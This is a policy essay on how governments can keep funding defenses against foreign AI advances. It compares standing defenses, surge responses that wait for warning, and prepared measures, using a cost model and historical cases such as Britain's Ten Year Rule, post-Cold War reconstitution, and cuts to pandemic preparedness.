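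A planner comparing two bids should ask each agency for the yearly cost of keeping its work as good as it is now, separate from the startup cost. For a defense, that covers replacements, training and drills. For intelligence collection, it covers recruiting new sources before the old ones are gone and some overlap between departing analysts and their successors.

Agencies can test collection as well, even though real breakthroughs are rare. Before a Chinese company releases a model, analysts can write down what they expect it to do, then check those predictions once anyone can download it. They can also use outside evidence alone to estimate how much computing power went into an American model, then ask the company for the true figure. If an agency's estimates get worse from year to year, then even if it still has a long list of sources, it has probably lost sources or people that it needs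 to replace.

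## Choosing defenses that will keep their funding

Renewal works only if legislators pay for it every year, including years when nothing happens. In the running example at p = 5%, standing defense costs $14.0 billion a year and relying on warning costs $15.0 billion. If Congress cuts off funding for standing defense for a year, the government saves $6 billion but has no protection, so that year costs $20.0 billion, the same as doing nothing. Standing defense is still cheaper on average than relying on warning if this happens in fewer than about one year in six.

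The result changes a great deal if the government spends the year after each cut rehiring people and replacing equipment. It then pays the $6 billion again for defenses that do not work yet, and that year costs $26.0 billion. Warning is then cheaper if cuts come more often than once every 18 years, provided nobody cuts the intelligence budget too.

### What voters reward

When a hospital repairs its software in time, nobody can point to the attack it avoided. The repairs cost money every year, but the attack may come under a later president, who would get the credit for being ready.

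Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested whether American voters reward spending on disaster relief and preparedness. For about 3,100 counties, they combined data on both kinds of federal spending, disaster damage, and votes in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Their regressions compare each county with itself over time and remove national swings, so a county that always floods or always votes Republican does not distort the result. When relief spending rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.8 percentage points in that county, or roughly one vote for every $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote. From 1985 to 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

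Yet a 1% increase in preparedness spending over two election cycles cost about $6.7 million and reduced damage in the next cycle by about $49.4 million, or $7.37 for each dollar spent. Counting savings in later cycles, Healy and Malhotra estimated about $15 per dollar, assuming 4% interest and protection that loses 6% of its value a year. *Ancestry diversity and investment in hazard mitigation* (2021) gives a range of $1.15 to $7 from studies of federal programs, so $15 is high by comparison.

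A planner should not apply these figures to AI, because they are averages for past projects, many of them flood works, which age slowly. Replacing the 6% yearly loss in Healy and Malhotra's formula with the 18-month half-life from the running example reduces the lifetime return to little more than $1.

Their data also cast doubt on some explanations for why preparedness spending won no votes. Voters did not reward even projects that began and ended within one presidential term, so the reason is probably not that the benefits came under a later government. Larger projects did no better than small ones. Relief won votes only when the government paid individuals directly, not when it funded public work such as clearing debris. Voters might also reward preparedness money paid to them directly, but too little of it went to individuals to tell.

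Later surveys suggest that voters do want prevention. *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) surveyed 2,932 Americans in 2021 and 2,104 in 2023. When asked whether the government should put disaster prevention or relief first, 69% chose prevention and 20% chose relief. Most Trump voters and most people with little trust in government also chose prevention, and support held up after respondents read arguments for relief. Ballot measures to fund prevention passed about as often as other measures.

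The two findings are compatible because a survey describes the choice to people and an election does not. Gilens and colleagues think voters may not hear about prevention spending. Politicians may also misjudge voters. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarizes research in which legislators typically thought the public cared more about relief than preparedness.

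People are unlikely to learn the value of preparedness from a disaster. Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, surveyed 2,618 Americans and found that those who had lived through disasters were no more willing to pay for preparedness than those who had not, but that information about its costs and effects changed people's support. In one experiment, respondents considered a dam that would prevent $20 million of flood damage, at a randomly chosen price of $2 million, $8 million or $14 million.

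Even Hurricane Katrina held people's attention only briefly. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents put repairing levees and pumps among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, in answer to a slightly different question, 2% of voters named hurricane protection as their top concern.

### Pandemic money from 2005 to 2023

In 2005, a bird flu that killed about half the people known to have caught it was spreading through Asia's poultry. President Bush asked Congress for $7.1 billion to prepare for a pandemic, and by June 2006 Congress had provided $6.1 billion. Some of that money paid for the masks that the national stockpile shipped during the 2009 swine flu pandemic, when Congress added $7.7 billion.

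That pandemic was milder than officials had feared, and attention faded. Most of the masks were not replaced. Federal grants to prepare hospitals for emergencies fell from $515 million in 2004 to about $276 million in 2020, a drop of about 60% after inflation. Ebola prompted a further $5.4 billion in funding in 2014, much of it for West Africa, but the hospital grants did not recover.

Congress began neglecting pandemic preparedness again while COVID-19 was still spreading. In September 2021 the White House proposed spending $65 billion over seven to ten years to prepare for the next pandemic, but Congress funded little of it. In March 2022 House leaders dropped $15.6 billion of COVID-19 money from a spending bill. Congress then let parts of the main law on pandemic preparedness expire in September 2023.

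Emergency money comes in lump sums and mostly buys things that then need yearly funding, which nobody has promised. A planner who gets a large sum after an AI scare should therefore favor defenses that cost little to maintain, such as manual controls, or ask for several years of upkeep in the same bill, because that money will be much harder to get two years later.

### AI bodies since 2023

The US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration created in 2023, has survived but been weakened. By February 2025 it had lost its director, and Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025) reported that the Trump administration was targeting it in mass firings of probationary employees. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* called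 "pro-innovation" and "pro-science." It was renamed again in 2026, after the President ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence," as Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy* explains.

The center also lost two directors in 2026. The first lasted a few days in April. The second, Chris Fall, resigned in July, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and the head of its parent institute has been acting director since. In June, Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that officials had told the center to pause public reports on its model reviews while the officials carried out an executive order. The center was still not publishing them in November. ABC News carried an Associated Press story in which two former officials said the White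 House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Some critics fear politics will now shape the center's findings, while others hope that being closer to the President will bring it more money.

All of this happened even though the center had political support. The President's science adviser told Congress in January that the center could use more resources, as FedScoop reported. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, defended the value of its research in *CAISI Letter* (2026), and a House committee voted unanimously to write the center into law. Its $10 million appropriation was never large, but its more serious losses in 2026 were its leadership and its freedom to publish. A planner watching only the budget would have missed both.

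Britain's institute has fared better. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and shifted its focus from questions such as bias to crime and national security. Four months later it received £240 million in the spending review. The new name may have helped by tying the institute to security, which the Treasury was already funding.

CISA has lost staff, and the administration has proposed a large cut to its budget for fiscal 2027. Congress created the agency by statute in 2018, but that did not protect it from shrinking.

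### Whether intelligence collection lasts better

The public record suggests that intelligence funding lasts better, at least in total. The National Intelligence Program grew from $43.5 billion in fiscal 2007 to $76.5 billion in 2024, a rise of about 16% after inflation. The program pays for large, old agencies with satellites, contractors and dedicated committees in Congress. Secrecy also helps, because opponents cannot campaign against programs they don't know about.

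But secrecy also hides cuts. If an agency moved ten analysts from Chinese AI to another subject, the total would not change and no newspaper would notice. Hospitals that lose a cybersecurity grant, by contrast, can complain in public.

Long-range warning work is also vulnerable to reorganization. In August 2025 the Director of National Intelligence announced a plan to cut her office by more than 40% and close a group that wrote long-range forecasts. The Senate Intelligence Committee's 2026 bill would go further by repealing the legal basis of the agencies' innovation unit, chief data officer, foreign languages program and two coordinating councils, and moving the functions of the National Intelligence University to the Pentagon's university. The agencies could continue some of this work without a statute, but tracking Chinese AI requires people who can read Chinese and handle large amounts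 of data. A planner should therefore find out who would take over the work before counting the savings.

Disputes over surveillance threaten a more important source, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets the NSA collect foreigners' messages from American companies without individual warrants. The law has an expiry date, so Congress must repeatedly debate whether to renew it. In April 2024, a proposal to require a warrant to search the collected messages for those of Americans failed in the House on a 212 to 212 tie. That change would have left the foreign collection in place, but a failure to renew the law could end it.

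The Senate bill would also restrict the Department of Homeland Security's intelligence office to matters with a foreign connection and bar it from collecting information on Americans. These limits would protect civil liberties, but they could slow the office's work on cyberattacks whose origin is still unknown.

Intelligence collection can even gain funding after it fails. After a surprise, investigators usually ask why nobody saw it coming, and the natural remedy is better intelligence. Langan Riekhof and Lin argue that this excuses the policymakers who failed to prepare. They want investigators to also ask why officials did not heed warnings, why they had no contingency plans, and what their inaction cost. A planner could cite that cost in the next budget request.

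They identify a motive but do not measure its effect on budgets, and the response to September 11 supports only part of their argument. Congress reorganized the intelligence agencies, but it also paid for federal airport screeners. Healy and Malhotra point out that airport security is unusually visible, which may be why it received money when levees did not.

### Ways to make funding last

| Method | How it helps | How it can fail |
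|---|---|---|
| Statute | Makes a body hard to abolish | Leaves staff and money to yearly decisions |
| Multi-year money | Carries a program through quiet years | Congress can take the money back |
| Everyday uses | Gives people a reason to oppose cuts | Users may pull the work toward their own needs |
| Duties on industry | Keep most of the cost out of the federal budget | Firms may do the minimum if nobody inspects them |
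| Published exercise results | Let voters see what they are paying for | Officials can stop publishing |

The House bill would establish the testing center in law. It would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 through 2032, Roll Call reports, and give the center a fourth name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argues that putting the center in law would make it harder for a hostile administration to abolish and might help it attract talent. That is probably right, but an authorization only permits spending, and appropriators would still decide each year how much of the $20 million to provide, if any. The center would be more useful if the bill also set a deadline for publishing each model review, with an exception for dangerous details.

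Multi-year funding is more secure because Congress provides the money in advance. In 2004 Congress set aside $5.6 billion over ten years to buy drugs and vaccines against biological and other unconventional weapons. Drug companies needed that assurance because the government would be almost the only customer. Congress later moved more than $2 billion of the fund to other purposes, so the money was less secure than it looked, though a signed contract is harder to undo than a plan.

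Defenses with everyday uses attract allies. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the testing center more money and support, presumably because it finds the center useful. That kind of support has a drawback, since a company would rather have a helpful tester than a strict one. Hospitals and water companies are safer allies for hardening programs, because they want their computers to work and so does the public.

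But popularity alone may not protect a program's funding. In the late 1990s a federal program called Project Impact gave communities $500,000 or $1 million each to prepare for disasters. Participants valued it, and the change in the Democrats' vote share from 1996 to 2000 was 1.9 points more favorable in participating counties than elsewhere, though Healy and Malhotra caution that other differences could explain this. The next administration still canceled the program, on the day of a 2001 earthquake near Seattle whose damage it had reportedly helped to limit.

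For hardening, legal requirements on industry have perhaps the best record. In August 2003, a blackout cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Congress responded in 2005 by authorizing mandatory reliability standards for the American grid, which took effect in 2007 and now cover cybersecurity. Charges on electricity users fund the body that writes the standards, so it does not depend on a yearly appropriation. Power companies can pass the cost of compliance on to their customers, but a small hospital has less room to do so. As the rural carriers with Huawei equipment showed, a requirement can stall when it comes without the money to meet it.

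Publishing the results of exercises costs the least and deals most directly with the problem of invisible success. A state could report that its hospitals took nine hours to restore their records this year, down from thirty last year, without revealing which machines had failed. Bechtel and Mannino's experiments suggest that evidence of this kind could increase support. But governments often prefer to keep poor results private. The public did not learn about the Crimson Contagion exercise until The New York Times published its findings in March 2020, when hospitals were already short of masks.

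### Defenses that outlive their purpose

Measures that protect a program's funding work whether or not the program is useful. In 1954 Congress began to subsidize wool, partly because the armed forces needed it for uniforms. The government took wool off its list of strategic materials in 1960, but the payments continued until 1995. Funding for an obsolete AI countermeasure could last as long, especially if one company makes it in an influential senator's state.

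A sunset clause ends a program on a fixed date unless legislators renew it, so the program's supporters have to show that the threat still exists and that the defense still works. An expiring authorization is different, because Congress often keeps paying for programs after their authorizations expire. In 2024 such programs received more than $500 billion. If the testing center's authorization ended in 2032, the center could also keep receiving money.

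The danger is that a good program will expire by accident. A 2015 law protects companies from some lawsuits when they share information about cyberattacks with the government and one another. It was written to expire after ten years unless Congress renewed it. The law had wide support, but Congress failed to renew it before a government shutdown in the fall of 2025, and companies lost the protection for six weeks.

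A better sunset clause would require an outside auditor to report a year before the deadline, and would continue the program for one more year if Congress had not voted by then. The auditor could check the assumptions about the rival that officials recorded when they bought the defense. Sunset clauses suit countermeasures against a single foreign program, perhaps with a term of about five years. They make less sense for backups at hospitals, which will still need them to recover from criminal attacks and faulty updates.

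## Deciding what to leave to warning

Some defenses don't need a sunset clause, because a government can wait for a warning before it buys them at all. Waiting is more likely to be the cheaper choice when:

- the government can build the defense quickly
- the defense would cost a lot to hold in readiness
- it decays fast, so most of an early purchase would go to waste
- the threat has visible precursors, such as new factories
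- starting by mistake does little harm.

Building speed and visible precursors matter most, because without both of them waiting provides no protection. The other conditions only change the price.

Decay is hard to judge. Equipment that will soon be obsolete is a poor choice for stockpiling, but a surge depends on the ability to make it, and that ability can fade just as fast. Britain after the First World War and the United States after the Cold War both saved money by relying on warning, and both had this problem.

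### Britain's Ten Year Rule

In August 1919 the British government told its armed forces to plan their budgets as if the empire would fight no great war for ten years. It badly needed to save money. According to Engelsberg Ideas' *The fourth arm of defence*, government debt rose from about 25% to 135% of national income during the First World War, and interest cost more than £300 million a year for most of the 1920s. Arthur Balfour, a former prime minister, objected that nobody could rule out war for the next ten years. In 1928 Winston Churchill, who then ran the Treasury, persuaded his colleagues to make the assumption permanent, so that the ten years began again every day.

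The rule probably saved less money than its reputation suggests. It had little effect on budgets before about 1924, and most of the fall in spending after 1919 came from sending the wartime army home. During Churchill's five years at the Treasury, defense spending fell from about 3% of national income to 2.7%, a difference of roughly £12 million a year, or 4% of the interest on the national debt.

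Britain let defenses worth much more than £12 million a year lapse. *Introductory*, the opening chapter of an official history of British war production, estimates that the three services together spent an average of £23 million a year on weapons and equipment from 1924 to 1933. The army's share was about £2 million. It had 375 tanks in 1936, 304 of them officially classed as obsolete, and was still using wooden dummies in exercises in 1937. Britain had at least four great armament firms in 1913 and only one by 1934. The Royal Arsenal at Woolwich employed 65,000 people in 1918 and fewer than 7,000 in 1933.

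Doubling the £23 million a year for the whole decade would have cost an extra £230 million, much less than the £382.5 million that Britain spent on defense in 1938–39 alone. But much of the extra equipment would have been useless by 1938. Waiting made sense for aircraft, because the RAF's new fighter of 1935 flew at 230 miles per hour, and a government that had bought hundreds of fighters in 1925 would still have needed Spitfires.

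It made sense partly because the Air Ministry kept the aircraft industry alive by sharing its few orders among about sixteen firms, so they could keep their designers and some of their factories. Even so, one firm tried to survive by making steel beer barrels. But when spending rose, there was an industry to expand. The workforce in aircraft factories doubled in the year to June 1939, and in September monthly aircraft output passed Germany's for the first time. Tank output overtook Germany's too, but tank design had nearly died out. Without the designers at Vickers-Armstrong, a private company, Britain would have had nowhere to develop a tank.

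The warning came in good time. Japan attacked Manchuria in 1931 and Shanghai early in 1932, and the service chiefs protested. The Cabinet dropped the rule in March 1932, seven and a half years before Britain went to war, but added that this did not justify higher spending while the economy was in such trouble. British Official Wireless' *British Army* reported that earlier that month the government had asked Parliament for an army budget £3.4 million below the previous year's. Canceling the annual camp of the Territorials, the army's part-time reserve, saved £1 million of that.

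The chiefs of staff then described serious deficiencies throughout the forces. According to The National Archives' *Extract from a review dated 1935 covering defence policy, 1923-1935* (1935), the response was a recommendation that a committee prepare a program for the worst of them. Defense spending rose from just over £100 million in 1932–33 to only £113.9 million in 1934–35. Large increases began in 1935, after intelligence reports on German rearmament. Even in 1937, a minister reminded the chiefs that rearmament must not interfere with normal trade.

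So Britain acted on the warning, but did very little for about three of the seven and a half years it had. During the Munich crisis of September 1938, six of the 26 fighter squadrons defending the country had the most modern aircraft. A year later 26 of 39 did, and the coastal radar stations were working. Britain was ready for an air war in 1939 but not in 1938, and it did not control which year the war would start.

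Most of the conditions for waiting held. Large forces were expensive to keep, aircraft went out of date quickly, Germany could not hide its rearmament for long, and a few needless squadrons would have done little harm. But Britain could not quickly rebuild skilled trades and armament firms that it had allowed to disappear, and the rule did not provide for keeping them.

### American plans to rebuild an army

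As the Soviet threat receded, the United States decided to keep enough forces for regional wars and to build new ones if a global rival appeared. It called building these new forces *reconstitution*. *Let's Put "War" Back Into Warfighting* (Tritten, 1994) distinguishes reconstitution from mobilization, which calls up existing reserves and increases production at existing factories. Reconstitution would have created new forces and factories almost from nothing.

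*The New Defense Strategy* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1991) describes a plan to cut active-duty personnel from 2.1 million to 1.6 million by the mid-1990s and to eliminate six army divisions, ten fighter wings and 110 naval vessels. *The Peace Dividend* (Mehuron, 1999) reports that the yearly defense budget, adjusted for inflation, fell from $368.7 billion in fiscal 1990 to $268.6 billion in 1999. The country saved about $680 billion over those nine years compared with keeping the budget at its 1990 level.

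Not all of that was due to reconstitution, since the collapse of the Soviet Union would have justified deep cuts anyway. Kaufmann (1992), in *Assessing the Base Force*, thought the remaining force was a relic of the Cold War and that the government could safely save another $200 billion in five years. But Larson, Orletsky and Leuschner (2001), in *Balancing Strategy, Forces, and Resources*, report that only about $15 billion of the $104 billion in savings promised in a 1993 review had appeared by 1999, while peacekeeping kept the smaller force much busier than planners had expected.

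The strategy did include some preparation. The army would keep two reserve divisions with all their equipment but few of their people. In *Defense Strategy for the 1990s*, Cheney (1993) proposed storing the equipment and production machinery that would take longest to replace, which he expected to be a cheap hedge. He also wanted early responses to a new threat to be reversible and unprovocative, so that responding by mistake would do little harm.

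By June 1994, Tritten writes, the Clinton administration had also virtually ended planning and funding for reconstitution, partly because the money could go to existing forces instead. The forces stayed small, but the government had given up much of the preparation that was supposed to make small forces safe. Even with a plan, rebuilding would have been slow. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had estimated that by the end of 1997 it would take two to four years to restart closed production lines and reach 1990 output. The armed forces already depended on a single supplier for some items, such as titanium extrusions and optical coatings. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *A Hole in the Strategy* had warned in 1991 that the industry might not be there when the country needed it.

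No global rival appeared in the 1990s, so nobody found out whether Washington would have acted in time. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs had spoken of eight to ten years' warning. Tritten answers that warning doesn't guarantee a response, because democracies faced with ambiguous evidence tend to delay, deny that anything important has changed, or even suppress findings that don't suit their policy. He prefers to use what the United States managed between September 1939 and Pearl Harbor as a guide.

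The war in Ukraine has since provided a partial test. When Russia invaded in 2022, American factories were making about 14,000 155-millimeter artillery shells a month. The Army decided that year to raise output to 100,000, with a deadline of October 2025 (Vandiver 2026). By March 2026 it had spent $4.5 billion on production and was making about 36,000. The Pentagon's inspector general attributed most of the shortfall to a new $469 million plant in Texas that had not produced one acceptable shell. But the plant was meant to supply only 30,000 shells a month, according to Task & Purpose, so the Army would still have been about 34,000 short if it had worked perfectly.

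Britain was slow to decide in 1932, but the Army in 2022 decided quickly and had the money. Its effort to build more shells still went wrong, even though shells are simpler than most weapons and the production lines had never closed. A planner should therefore treat an untested estimate of building time as a minimum.

### Sorting the AI measures

In both countries, skills and production lines were harder to get back than equipment. That suggests doing the slow parts of some defenses in advance and leaving the expensive parts until a warning arrives. For such a *prepared measure*, the government might draft the law, sign the contracts and train a small staff ahead of time.

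| Measure | When to pay for it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Software patching | Standing | A new hacking model may give only a few months' warning, and criminals use the same flaws every day |
| New encryption | Standing | Replacement takes years, and rivals can record messages now to read later |
| Offline backups and manual controls | Standing | They age slowly and help after any outage |
| A team that tests AI models | Standing | It is small, slow to assemble, and needed to judge the warning itself |
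| Vaccines and drugs | Prepared: keep factories and trial plans ready, then make the product | Nobody can make a vaccine for an unknown germ, but factories take years to build |
| Emergency powers over computing | Prepared: pass the law and keep records of chips, then use the powers | Officials can't control chips they can't find, and using the powers by mistake would be costly |
| Reserve computing | Prepared: sign contracts for priority access, then take it up | Idle chips are expensive and soon out of date |
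| Defenses against a particular AI-guided weapon | Prepared: test prototypes, then manufacture | The rival would need factories and crews, which satellites can often see |
| Taking exposed services offline | Surge | It takes minutes, costs a lot for every day it lasts, and is easy to reverse |

No single condition is enough to decide what to leave to warning. For example, the testing team's skills decay fast, which would normally be a reason to wait before hiring, but a team hired after the warning would arrive too late to judge the warning.

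Few measures on the list are purely surge measures. Even taking services offline goes better if each agency has decided beforehand which ones it can do without. If a draft budget contains a long list of surge measures, the planner should check whether any of them depend on prepared staff, signed contracts or legal powers that don't exist.

Reserve computing might be useful for searching the country's software for flaws after a warning. If one top-end AI server costs $300,000, a thousand would cost $300 million and lose value every year in storage. Instead of buying them, the government could sign a contract that lets it take over rented servers. The Pentagon has long had a similar arrangement in the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, which counts commercial airliners toward the aircraft available in an emergency. But everyone may want the servers at once, as hospitals did with masks in 2020, so the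 contract has to give the government priority.

Emergency powers over computing are the most controversial item. A government might use them to stop a dangerous foreign model from running on rented American chips, or to turn domestic data centers over to defensive work. They would not reach chips in China. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) is mainly about a different use, an international halt to dangerous AI development, but its analysis of timing applies here too. Most AI computing power is now in relatively few large data centers, which makes it easy to track. Barnett argues that once the chips have spread widely, the spread may be effectively impossible to reverse.

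He also explains why speed matters. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but the finished model can run on a few. A government that has kept good records could therefore stop a domestic training run fairly easily, but would have much more trouble finding every copy of a model that already exists.

This adds to the original list the condition that waiting is safe only if the option will still be available later. The records cost little compared with the powers they support, so the government should start keeping them now even if it never expects to use the powers. Opponents will reasonably say that a law written for emergencies invites misuse, since a mistaken shutdown could take hospital records offline. The law should name who decides, require evidence, and end each order after a few days unless a court or Congress extends it.

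Mengesha and colleagues give some support for preparing these powers. In their pilot, the only capabilities that the very worst scenarios required and merely catastrophic ones did not were those for containing computing, models, deployed systems and infrastructure. They rated too few capabilities for this to be strong evidence. If the result holds up, a government could insure against the worst cases by preparing a short list of capabilities, without buying everything else.

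### How preparation makes short warnings useful

Preparation and intelligence also make each other more valuable. Of ten hypothetical foreign breakthroughs, two come with no warning, one with three months' warning, two with six months' and five with ten months'. A surge that takes eight months without preparation is in time for five of them. If the government has already signed contracts and trained staff, so that the surge takes five months, it is in time for seven with no additional intelligence.

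Intelligence can show which preparations to finish first, and people who have planned a defense know what they need to find out about the rival. A team preparing to mass-produce drone defenses, for example, would ask intelligence collectors how the rival's drones navigate and leave out many other questions.

In the running example, suppose this preparation costs $1.5 billion a year on top of the $1 billion for collection. At p = 3%, the mixed strategy costs, in billions of dollars,

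2.5 + (0.021 + 0.097) × 8 + 0.03 × (1 − 0.7 × 0.7) × 400 = 9.6.

That is slightly cheaper than any pure strategy. The yearly costs at other probabilities are:

| Chance per year | Doing nothing | Standing defense | Relying on warning | Warning with preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | **4.0** | 7.6 | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| 3% | 12.0 | 10.8 | 9.7 | **9.6** |
| 5% | 20.0 | 14.0 | 15.0 | **13.7** |
| 10% | 40.0 | **22.0** | 28.1 | 24.2 |
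| Largest regret | 18.0 | 3.6 | 6.1 | **2.2** |

The mix is cheapest when p is between about 2.8% and 5.5%. The government would do better to spend nothing at 1%, and to rely on standing defenses at 10%. But a planner who can't tell which of the four probabilities is right would lose at most $2.2 billion a year by picking the mix, compared with $3.6 billion for standing defenses.

The mix's cost advantage could easily disappear. At p = 3%, the 20 extra points of hit rate are worth about $1.63 billion, and the preparation costs $1.5 billion. If preparation raised the hit rate only to 65%, the mix would cost $10.0 billion at 3% and $14.4 billion at 5%, more than the best pure strategy at either probability. Its largest regret would be $3.5 billion, still a little below that of standing defense. So the better argument for the mix is that it limits the cost of being wrong about p, though this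 too depends on preparation working reasonably well.

It also reduces the chance of the worst outcome. At p = 3%, the chance of the full $400 billion loss within ten years falls from about 14% under plain warning to about 9%. That is still high enough that some governments would pay more for standing defenses.

The example treats defense as one purchase, but a real budget contains many. A planner should repeat the calculation for each measure in the table, because the right answer for encryption may be wrong for drones.

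The mix also depends on preparation that is easy to cut. Suppose a government at p = 5% chooses the mix over standing defense, and legislators later cut the preparation because it has produced no visible results. The government then relies on plain warning, which costs $15.0 billion a year, compared with $14.0 billion for standing defense. This is roughly what happened to reconstitution. Preparation therefore needs its own line in the budget, so that anyone who cuts it can see that the smaller force or thinner defense depends on it.

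### Signs that the split is out of date

Britain had a sensible procedure for revising the Ten Year Rule. *The Basis of Service Estimates*, a 1928 Cabinet record, called for a review each year before the services drew up their budgets. One official had to remind the prime minister when it was due. Any department that came to doubt the rule's assumption had to ask for an earlier review.

The weakness was that the assumption stayed in force unless somebody overturned it. In 1931 the prime minister, Ramsay MacDonald, wanted to drop the rule, but his foreign secretary fought successfully to keep it. If the rule had expired each year unless ministers renewed it, the foreign secretary would have had to persuade them to assume another ten years of peace.

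Larson and colleagues recommend choosing signposts in advance to show whether a plan's assumptions still hold. For the running example and the table of measures, useful signs would include:

- **The warning interval shrinks.** If Chinese models trail American ones by three months and a prepared surge takes five, the government should make that defense a standing one or find a way to finish it faster.
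- **A drill runs late.** A surge that takes seven months in practice, when the plan says five, is no longer in time for a six-month warning.
- **Sources close.** If Chinese developers stop publishing or analysts' predictions about new models get worse, the hit rate has probably fallen.
- **False alarms become common.** At p = 3%, standing defense becomes cheaper than the mix when the yearly chance of a false alarm passes about 26%.
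- **The estimate of p changes.** Above about 5.5%, standing defense is cheaper. Below about 2.8%, the preparation is no longer worth its cost.
- **Standing defenses get cheaper.** If AI tools that repair software cut the yearly cost from $6 billion to $5 billion, standing defense would beat the mix at any p above about 3.5%.

A planner would have to recalculate these thresholds for real programs. As with checks on readiness, somebody outside the program should watch each sign.

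Each warning sign also needs a response that officials have planned and priced in advance. Britain had no rearmament program ready when it gave up the Ten Year Rule, and it did not start spending on the scale the danger required until 1935. An AI budget could include a reserve that officials may spend on named defenses as soon as a sign appears, while Congress considers the rest of the response.
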